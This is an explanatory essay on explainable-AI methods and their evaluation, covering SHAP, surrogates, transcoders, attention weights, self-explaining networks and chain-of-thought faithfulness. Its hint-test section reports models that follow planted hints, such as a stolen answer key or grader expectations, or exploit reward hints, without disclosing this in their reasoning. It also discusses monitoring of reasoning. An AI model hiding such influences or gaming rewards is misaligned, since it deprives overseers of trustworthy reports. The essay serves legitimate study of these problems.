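The number of combinations doubles with every feature and passes a million at 20, so programs estimate Shapley values from random orders. Suppose that the first camera happened to come before the second in seven of ten orders. The estimate would be (0.73, 0.27, 0.5), which still sums to 1.5, so checking the sum would not reveal the error. Lundberg and Lee found a more efficient way, Kernel SHAP. They prove that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if a copy that keeps k of M features has the weight

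(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. This weighting has little to do with closeness. With 20 features, a copy that keeps only one counts as much as a copy that keeps 19, and nearly 50,000 times as much as a copy that keeps ten.

### Trees, rules and automata

Model translation builds a surrogate for a whole dataset, so nobody has to choose a neighbourhood. An engineer runs the network on every example, records its outputs, and trains a decision tree to predict those outputs instead of the true labels. The tree reaches each prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions.

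Such a tree can be easy to read or closely match the original, but often not both. If the alarm's sensor readings are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tree that checks only whether either camera reports at least 0.75 agrees with the alarm on 81% of inputs. A larger tree could first check whether the radar reports at least 0.5, then use a camera threshold of 0.625 if it does and 0.875 if it does not. This raises agreement to 91%. Raising it further takes more branches, because the alarm weighs radar against cameras smoothly and a tree can only approximate that in steps.

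Ras and colleagues describe "soft" decision trees that Frosst and Hinton trained on a network's predictions. These trees performed better than ordinary trees trained directly on the data, but worse than the network. Ras and colleagues still call it a myth that a distilled model must underperform, since it can learn from the network which features matter. The soft trees partly support this view, because imitating the network improved their performance but did not raise it to the network's level.

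Other surrogates suit networks that read a sequence item by item. Murdoch and Szlam scored how much each word contributed to such a network's output, collected phrases that consistently scored high, and used them as the rules of a simple classifier. Hou and Zhou turned networks into finite-state automata, machines that are in one of a few states and change state with each item they read. The network's internal values tend to form clusters, and the method treats each cluster as a state. A person can trace the automaton by hand, but the method works only for sequence networks that give yes-or-no answers.

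A surrogate can agree closely with the original and still work differently. Suppose that both cameras gave the same score on every recorded drive. A surrogate that adds half the radar's value to the second camera's score would match the alarm on all of those drives. If mud then covered the second lens, the alarm could still sound because of the first camera, but the surrogate would predict silence. Ras and colleagues therefore treat a distilled model's explanation as a hypothesis about the network, and note that it reveals little about the network's internal representations.

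### Replacement models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, use imitation on parts of a network. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process each token's information. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few of the transcoder's units, called features, active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

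Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, scaled this up at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with these features and left attention unchanged. With 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used different prompts, so the two figures are not comparable.

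To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns at their recorded values. The result matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. The exact match is not evidence of a good explanation. Similarly, if a surrogate of the alarm returned 1.3, an engineer could add 0.2 to reach 1.5, but the 0.2 would remain unexplained and would be wrong for other readings.

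These reconstruction errors are substantial, averaging about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features. In an attribution graph, which traces how features influence each other and the output, the errors appear as nodes with no inputs. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features. Another prompt used odd spelling to disguise a request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

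The graphs still produce hypotheses that researchers can test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph for its answer, "Austin", shows a path through a feature for Texas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that when the researchers suppressed this feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features come from the transcoder, but the original model produced the changed answer, so the change is much better evidence than matching outputs.

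Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap in the explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to the label of the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. The research group OpenMOSS has since built "complete replacement models", which also replace attention. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, now generates their graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

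### The same output by another route

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can return the same sorted list by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also used a test model with known features. Its transcoder reproduced the outputs with 1% error, but the average similarity between its output directions and the true ones was 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match.

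The true features of real models are unknown, so researchers change something in both the original and the simpler model and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found the effects reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy, Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to match the original's slopes as well as its outputs.

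Researchers also disagree about whether transcoders are the right replacement. Ameisen and colleagues found that they clearly outperformed the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reproduced that result, then kept only the most active neurons and trained a single linear correction for each MLP's output. This replacement came closer to the original's output probabilities than transcoders did, though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Across 13 open transcoders, about half of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons, and the other features varied more from one training run to the next. Transcoders did capture fine detail better, with a feature that responded to a given two-word phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

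### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should not rely on explanations of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. A surrogate that always agreed with the original model could replace it. If the surrogate disagrees in a tenth of cases, its explanations of those cases are wrong, and the people affected don't know whether their case is one of them. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as short rule lists, and argues that these are often about as accurate as black boxes on tabular data with meaningful features.

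Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that only a complete description of a model can be entirely faithful to it. They ask for faithfulness near one input, which is easier to achieve, but explanations can still conflict, as the alarm's three neighbourhoods show. A better reply is that an imperfect explanation can still reveal a fault. Seeing the word "Posting" in LIME's explanation was enough to discredit the atheism classifier, however rough the approximation was. This helps someone looking for reasons to reject a model, but it is much less useful to an applicant who needs the actual reason for a refusal.

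Another reply is that a readable model may not be accurate enough. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. The soft decision trees remained less accurate than the network even after learning from it. But learning from the network did improve them, so a black box can help to produce a better readable model, which engineers could then use in its place, as Rudin would prefer. Ras and colleagues cite her when they advise readers to check whether they need a deep network at all. That check is practical for a loan decision based on twenty meaningful attributes, because a team can train both kinds of model and compare their accuracy. For open-ended text, no rule list can do what a large language model does, so following Rudin's advice there would mean keeping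 such models out of high-stakes decisions.

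## Models that produce their own explanations

For tasks that no rule list can do, engineers can still design a network that gives an explanation with each output. Ras and colleagues call these intrinsic methods, the third family in their survey. Engineers choose the form of the explanation before training so that the network can learn to produce it. They can also watch the explanations change as the network learns. But intrinsic methods are harder to apply than post-hoc ones, because training often involves several models at once and takes more computing power.

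### Attention weights as explanations

Many networks that process text contain an attention mechanism, which determines how much each word counts in the next step of the calculation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe a typical one. The network first turns each word t into a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state. A scoring function φ compares each hidden state with a query Q, such as a question about the text. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these to average the hidden states:

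αₜ = exp(φ(hₜ, Q)) / Σₛ exp(φ(hₛ, Q)),  h_α = Σₜ αₜhₜ

The network then calculates its output from the average h_α. Since the weights come with every output, people often display them as a heatmap and take a high weight to mean that the word mattered. In a translation network, the weights form a grid with one weight for each pair of input and output words.

The obstacle alarm could combine its two cameras in this way instead of taking the maximum. If each camera's score is ten times its reading, readings of 1 and 0.9 give scores of 10 and 9, weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and a combined reading of 0.973. Swapping the two weights would lower the combined reading to 0.927, a drop of less than 5%, but the heatmap would now show the other camera as the important one.

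### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations mainly on networks that read text in both directions, for tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDb, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.3 between attention and leaving words out. Gradients and leaving words out generally agreed with each other much better. In a simpler network that processes each word separately,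 the agreement between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect the difference arises because the first network reads the text in both directions. Each hidden state may then contain information from every word, so a weight on the hidden state for "waste" is not a weight on that word alone.

For the second test, they kept the rest of the network fixed and shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The output often barely moved, even when the original weights had concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, and often found very different ones. In one negative review, the network had given "waste" a high weight, but weights that favoured "was" produced the same output. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in such a record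 are strong evidence of the disease, and moving the weights away from them changed the prediction. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated these experiments on other medical tasks and found that altering the weights left the prediction unchanged in a significant majority of cases.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that a network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, so the weights can't be exchanged at will. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights one text at a time, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so many different sets of weights can lead to the same single output number.

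Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the networks needed attention by making all attention weights equal. On a set of news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped that dataset because attention that a network does not need cannot explain its output. On diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the original network from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a good deal between runs, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

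Next, they trained a second network to give the same outputs as the first but with attention weights as different as possible. It minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ‖α_b)

where the first term measures how far the two networks' outputs differ, the second how far their weights differ, and λ sets the balance. They then gave weights from both networks to a simple model that looks at each word without its context. The table shows this simple model's F1 scores.

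| Weights used by the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the second network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every task, and the second network's weights did much worse on three of the four. So attention weights carry information about which words are useful for a task. But this does not show that the original network relied on those words, which was the question Jain and Wallace had asked. The second network's results partly support them. With a suitable λ, its F1 score on IMDb was 0.906, as good as the original's 0.902, although its weights were very different. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should make anyone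 looking for the one faithful explanation hesitate, but argue that attention can still provide a plausible one.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers and found that attention predicts importance, but noisily. Gradients sometimes predicted which weights affected the output better than the weights' size did. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) questions whether attention should be tested by its agreement with other explanations. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, none of the explanations it compared correlated strongly with one another, so attention's disagreement with any one of them proves little. The same problem arises with the alarm, whose gradient, occlusion and Shapley scores differ even though it has no attention.

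### Training a network to explain itself

In joint training, a network learns to produce an explanation alongside its prediction. In the general form that Ras and colleagues give, training minimises the average over N examples of

w · L(yₙ, y′ₙ) + L(eₙ, e′ₙ)

The first loss compares the network's prediction yₙ with the correct answer y′ₙ, and the second compares its explanation eₙ with a target explanation e′ₙ. The weight w determines how much accuracy counts relative to the explanation.

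The explanation may be a written rationale. Hendricks and colleagues, for example, built an image classifier that also writes a sentence justifying its choice of class. The sentence generator receives the class as one of its inputs, and its training rewards details specific to that class. Readers without technical training can understand such sentences, but collecting enough human-written examples takes time. Ras and colleagues also note that the generated explanations can be inconsistent.

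A more basic problem is that the second loss rewards a sentence for resembling the target, whether or not it describes how the network reached its prediction. An alarm trained on explanations that always read "the first camera detected an obstacle" could get a perfect explanation score and still print that sentence when only the second camera had detected anything. Liu and colleagues link the two tasks more closely. They also feed the explanations into the classifier and penalise differences between its outputs for generated explanations, human-written ones and the original text. This encourages explanations that support the same class as the text, but the network may still have chosen that class for another reason.

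Lei and colleagues partly avoid the problem by having their network select its explanation before it makes a prediction. One part of the network selects a few words from a review, and another predicts the sentiment from those words alone. The network needs no human-written rationales, but readers can't tell from the selected words why the first part chose them.

Concept-based networks calculate predictions from quantities that people can name. In the self-explaining network of Melis and Jaakkola, an encoder turns the input into concept values hᵢ(x), and another component gives each concept a relevance θᵢ(x) for that input. The network then combines them, for example as Σ θᵢ(x) · hᵢ(x). Each term is part of both the prediction and the explanation. The obstacle alarm would fit this form with two concepts, "a camera sees an obstacle" with value 1 and relevance 1, and "the radar sees an obstacle"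 with value 1 and relevance 0.5. Their contributions of 1 and 0.5 add up to the output of 1.5. This explanation is exact, but it does not show which camera set the first concept, because that happens inside the encoder.

Prototype networks classify an input by comparing it with learned examples, called prototypes. Li and colleagues built one in which an encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers. The network measures the distance from this list to each prototype, and a final layer turns a weighted sum of the distances into class probabilities. A decoder can draw each prototype as a picture. ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues, compares patches of the image instead. It links each prototype to a patch from a training photograph, so a reader can see which part of a new image resembles which training patch, and how much the resemblance added to the class score.

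These similarity scores are part of the calculation that produces the prediction, so an engineer who sets one of them to zero can work out from the final layer how the class scores will change. Deleting a written rationale, by contrast, may not change the prediction. Ras and colleagues therefore describe the explanations of Li's network as faithful to what it computes, but add that a reader can trace its reasoning only partially. A prototype network may score two patches as similar because of their shape, their colour, or something that people would not notice, and the similarity score does not show which. Prototypes also suit only classification and usually require a new network design.

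### The written reasoning of language models

The self-explanation most people see today is the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Users can request it by telling the model to think step by step, and developers train "reasoning models" to write it at length. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 21.7% relied on the text as an account of the model's reasoning, for instance to diagnose errors or to argue that a system was safe. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. A language model classified the papers from excerpts, so these figures are estimates.

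Chain of thought fits the scheme of Ras and colleagues poorly. It resembles an intrinsic explanation because the model delivers it with the answer. But in the joint training they describe, a separate loss term trains the model to explain, whereas developers often reward reasoning models for correct answers, and the chain of thought develops as a means of reaching them. The model also takes its earlier words as input when it writes the next ones, so a written step can change the answer, which may not be true of a rationale learned through joint training. Yet the text does not describe the many layers of arithmetic that produce each word. An explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer.

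Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even if it doesn't describe every internal step. Lyu and colleagues guarantee part of this by having a model translate the question into a program, which is then run to produce the answer. The program shows how the system got from the translation to the answer, but not why the model translated the question as it did, and many questions cannot be translated into programs.

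### Planting a hint

Researchers usually cannot list every factor behind an answer, so they add one themselves. In a hint test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

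Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct option in the worked examples always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The written reasoning contained a detailed argument for the wrong answer and never mentioned the pattern.

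In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models six types of hint on questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

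*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It used 498 questions from the same two sources and always hinted at a wrong answer. Three of the hints cited a Stanford professor, the model's own previous answer, or an answer key that someone had accessed without permission. The other three moved the target answer to option A, put it in a metadata field, or described what an automated grader expected. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint. Young ran each version of a question once, so a few of these switches may have been accidental.

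With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, and the type of hint mattered more. The reasoning mentioned the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and the grader in 77.7%, but the professor in only 53.9% and the model's own previous answer in 35.5%. Readers who rely on this reasoning are therefore more likely to learn that a model broke a rule than that it deferred to an authority.

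The rates also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier result. He suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and updates to the model may explain the difference. A second judging procedure, which accepted any matching keyword and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, raised the overall rate to 82.6% and gave 97.3% for the professor hint. Much of the gap probably comes from texts that mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer.

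Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but final answers are usually short, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences.

Reasoning can also be incomplete when nobody has planted a hint. Barez and colleagues describe texts that give the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the change. Lindsey and colleagues found another kind of gap when they used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some of the features involved worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits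 and carrying the one. A reader could not have detected the mismatch from the text, because carrying the one is a correct method. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore look for unfaithful reasoning inside the model. They trace its computation through the layers for each word it writes and train a classifier on the traces.

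### What incomplete reasoning can still tell a reader

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because any short account of a computation spread over millions of numbers has to leave things out. In their hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the texts did not mention the hint. When they replaced those texts with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and up to 60% for one model, so the reasoning had influenced those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. Further experiments indicated that a hint can change the written reasoning, which in turn changes the answer.

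They also sampled the models repeatedly. If c of n texts mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen texts does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For the professor hint, faithful@k rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence of incompleteness, since more attempts would not help if the model could not report the hint. But faithful@16 can be high even when few texts mention the hint. If 16 of 128 texts mention it, faithful@16 is 0.90, but a user who reads one text has a one-in-eight chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

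Both papers are compatible with using the text as evidence. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but verify them before treating them as explanations. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a monitor needs only reasoning that correlates with the behaviour it is meant to detect. If a model writes that it will copy the answer key, a supervisor can act on that sentence even if the rest of the text leaves out much of the computation.

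The absence of such a sentence is weaker evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward, the models' reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. Models also differ in how much a supervisor can learn from their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

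## How surveys sort the criteria and the ways of judging explanations

An explanation can pass a hint test and still be too long to read, change completely when the input changes slightly, or have no effect on its reader's decision. Surveys sort these requirements either by how researchers judge explanations or by the criteria a good explanation should meet. If the Confiance.ai programme meant in 2023 that explainability is divided by the tests people use to judge explanations, the categories in these surveys might be its parts.

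### Real tasks, simplified tasks and formulas

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task. For a diagnostic model, doctors would diagnose patients using its explanations, and researchers would check whether the doctors made fewer errors. An important baseline is how much the users would benefit from explanations written by other people for the same task.

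Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, which lay people can often do. In counterfactual simulation, for example, participants see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to produce a different output. Suppose the obstacle alarm, max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃, outputs 1.5 at (1, 0.9, 1), and participants must say how to lower the output to 0.5. Switching off both cameras would do this, but someone who relied on the occlusion scores (0.1, 0, 0.5) would probably conclude that the cameras hardly matter.

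In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a score that stands in for the quality of an explanation, without involving participants. They may count the branches of a decision tree, for instance, on the assumption that people understand smaller trees better. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, in this case by showing that smaller trees are easier to understand. But they also accept proxies for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

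To find good proxies for real applications, "Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" suggests filling in a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells. Researchers could then look for the factors that make a method work for some tasks and not others. The paper acknowledges that this would be expensive because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

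Many surveys use a simpler division between human-centred evaluation, which includes both levels that involve people, and objective evaluation, which uses computed metrics. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) calls this division one of the most prevalent in the literature and cites Vilone and Longo's 2021 review, among others. The word "objective" is slightly misleading, because tests with people, such as forward simulation, can be objective too.

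*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects arguments for evaluating explanations without people. User studies are slow, expensive and rarely replicable, and many rely on online platforms that critics accuse of paying workers poorly. Small changes in an explainer's settings can also generate thousands of explanations, far more than participants could assess. Users also tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so methods that reflect the network more closely may score worse in user studies. These arguments don't show that a computed score can replace a test of whether explanations help anyone. Dembinsky and colleagues, who review only computed metrics, still call evaluation with people the gold standard for that question.

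### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Nauta and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that a plausible explanation may not truthfully reflect the model's reasoning.

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, as when it shows that the text classifier relied on the word "Posting" to recognise atheism. The reason is absurd, but the classifier did use it. An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Nauta and colleagues describe work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the model. A viewer may find a highlighted outline of a dog beside the label "dog" convincing, although the heatmap would look much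 the same whatever the model had learned.

A reader cannot separate the two properties by looking at an explanation. If a model labels a photograph "bird" and the heatmap highlights the sky, either the model relies on the sky, or it relies on the bird and the explainer is wrong. If the heatmap highlights the bird instead, the model may be sound, or an unfaithful explainer may be hiding its flaw. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that judging by eye can therefore reduce trust in a good model or, worse, increase trust in a bad one.

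Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three evaluated the method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five tested it with users. None of the conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the share tested with users may be higher across the whole field. Some of the other papers may still have met the condition set by Doshi-Velez and Kim, because a paper can use a proxy that someone else has validated.

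Ras and colleagues write that trust in a decision is built on a rationale that is easy to interpret and relatable, connects the decision with its context or the user's experience, and reflects the user's own intermediate thinking. They call these characteristics qualitative. But all of these characteristics concern the user, and an invented rationale could have them all. This means they describe plausibility, and even if plausibility is qualitative, faithfulness may not be.

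### The twelve properties of Co-12

Nauta and colleagues, who use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, argue that explainability is not something a system either has or lacks. From the literature on what makes a good explanation, they drew twelve properties, called Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". Six concern the content of an explanation:

- Correctness: how faithful the explanation is to the model.
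- Completeness: how much of the model's behaviour it covers.
- Consistency: whether identical inputs get identical explanations.
- Continuity: whether similar inputs get similar explanations.
- Contrastivity: whether it shows why the model gave this output and not another.
- Covariate complexity: how easily people can understand the features it uses and their interactions.

Three properties concern presentation. Compactness is the size of the explanation, composition is its format and organisation, and confidence is whether it includes accurate information about probability or certainty. The other three concern the user. Context is how relevant the explanation is to the user's needs, coherence is how well it agrees with what the user knows and believes, and controllability is how much the user can influence it.

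Nauta and colleagues summarise correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". Their notion of completeness is broader than the one used in integrated gradients, which requires only that attributions add up to the change in output. Dembinsky and colleagues combine the two criteria because they find them hard to evaluate separately. The alarm example suggests a reason to keep them separate. Its occlusion scores are correct about what happens when one sensor goes silent, but they leave most of the output unexplained. An engineer who knew only that the scores did badly on a combined criterion would not know whether to fix their correctness or their completeness.

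The properties can also conflict. A printout of every number in a network is complete but not at all compact. Continuity can conflict with correctness, for example if the alarm's readings change from (1, 0.99, 1) to (0.99, 1, 1). The output stays at 1.5, but integrated gradients moves all of the cameras' credit from the first to the second. Shapley values barely change, from (0.505, 0.495, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.505, 0.5), so they do better on continuity. But the jump in integrated gradients correctly reflects that a different camera now sets the maximum.

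Authors also disagree about consistency. Some require that identical inputs get identical explanations, and also that two models get the same explanation if they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that relevance propagation fails the second requirement. Dembinsky and colleagues leave it out of their definition because different models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. The second requirement makes sense if explanations describe a model's input-output behaviour, but not if they describe how the model computes its outputs.

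Later researchers have used Co-12 as a checklist. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, tests explanations for correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It measures coherence by how closely the results of different explanation methods match. This is easy to compute, but two methods could produce the same explanation even if no user would find it plausible.

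### The metrics in the VXAI review

Dembinsky and colleagues surveyed the computed metrics for such criteria. They read 866 publications in full and kept 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of an old one. They merged the more than 400 metrics they found into 41 groups and sorted the groups along three dimensions.

One dimension is the criterion that a metric addresses. There are seven:

- Parsimony: the explanation is concise.
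- Plausibility: it matches human expectations.
- Coverage: every case has an explanation.
- Fidelity: the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, which other authors call faithfulness.
- Continuity: similar cases get similar explanations.
- Consistency: repeating the procedure gives the same explanation.
- Efficiency: the explainer is quick and works for many models.

The other dimensions are the type of explanation (such as attributions, surrogates or written text) and how far a metric intervenes in the model or data. Thirteen groups of metrics use only the explanation and the input, and another thirteen also require observing the model. Seven change the input, and six change the model, for example by retraining it. The remaining two require data or models prepared so that researchers know the right explanation.

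Eighteen groups of metrics measure fidelity directly and three do so in part, while twelve address plausibility and only one addresses efficiency. These counts do not show which criteria are easiest to measure. Run time needs only one metric, while fidelity has many partly because there is no accepted way to measure it. For written explanations, the kind that chatbot users see, Dembinsky and colleagues found only two groups of metrics with direct support in the literature, though they think another 15 could be adapted.

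The most widely proposed approach, with 119 references, compares explanations with known answers in a dataset. Sometimes researchers build the dataset so that they know which features matter. In others, people mark the parts of an image or text that they consider important, and explanations score higher when they pick out the same parts. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that this tends to measure plausibility instead of fidelity. If a model recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful heatmap will highlight the grass and get a low score because the annotators marked the cow.

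Few of the metrics have thresholds that separate good explanations from bad ones. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several metrics and comparing the scores with those of random explanations, which at least shows whether an explainer does better than chance. They did not run the metrics, so their review does not show how often metrics for the same criterion agree.

### Appropriate trust as a common outcome

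A review of computed metrics leaves out how people use explanations. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) examined fifteen earlier surveys and grouped their criteria into eleven measurable ones. Four of these appeared in more than half of the surveys: the model's performance, fidelity, users' satisfaction with the explanation, and appropriate trust. Löfström and colleagues found no threshold for an acceptable level of any criterion.

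Löfström and colleagues propose comparing explanation methods by appropriate trust, by which they mean how well users distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones and act accordingly. This is much the same as appropriate reliance. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user who accepts every prediction trusts it completely and makes 20 mistakes. Another user accepts 72 of the correct predictions and rejects 15 of the wrong ones. She trusts the model less, but her trust is more appropriate because she makes the right choice in 87 cases.

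Some surveys argue that a user's subjective reactions to an explanation all shape her mental model, which is her understanding of how the system behaves. Researchers cannot easily compare these reactions between studies, but they can observe how often she follows the system's correct predictions. This score also depends on her expertise, the task and the system's errors, so a study needs a group without explanations to measure what the explanations contributed. Researchers also could not tell from a low score whether the explanation was unfaithful or merely hard to understand.

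### The refined criteria from Dagstuhl

In 2025, researchers met for a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to work on reusable designs for evaluating explanations. In their report, Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, criticise earlier criteria for concentrating on technical aspects. The seminar's refined list states for each criterion whether the evidence comes from the model or from people, and whether it is objective or subjective:

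| Criterion | Source of evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | People | Subjective |
| Actual understanding | People | Objective |
| Fidelity | Model | Objective |
| Stability | Model and people | Both |
| Performance of person and AI together | People | Objective |
| Self-reported trust | People | Subjective |
| Appropriate reliance | People | Objective |

This avoids assuming that evidence from people must be subjective. It also lets researchers compare how well users think they understand a system with how well they actually understand it, which matters because overconfident users may rely on the system too much. Stability counts as both objective and subjective because people may have to judge which inputs or explanations are similar.

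Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before testing it with users, while Doshi-Velez and Kim prefer to run experiments with people before computing scores. These recommendations are compatible because they concern different kinds of score. The size of a decision tree is a proxy for how well people understand the tree, so only people can validate that proxy. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model, and asking users whether they like the explanation cannot establish this.

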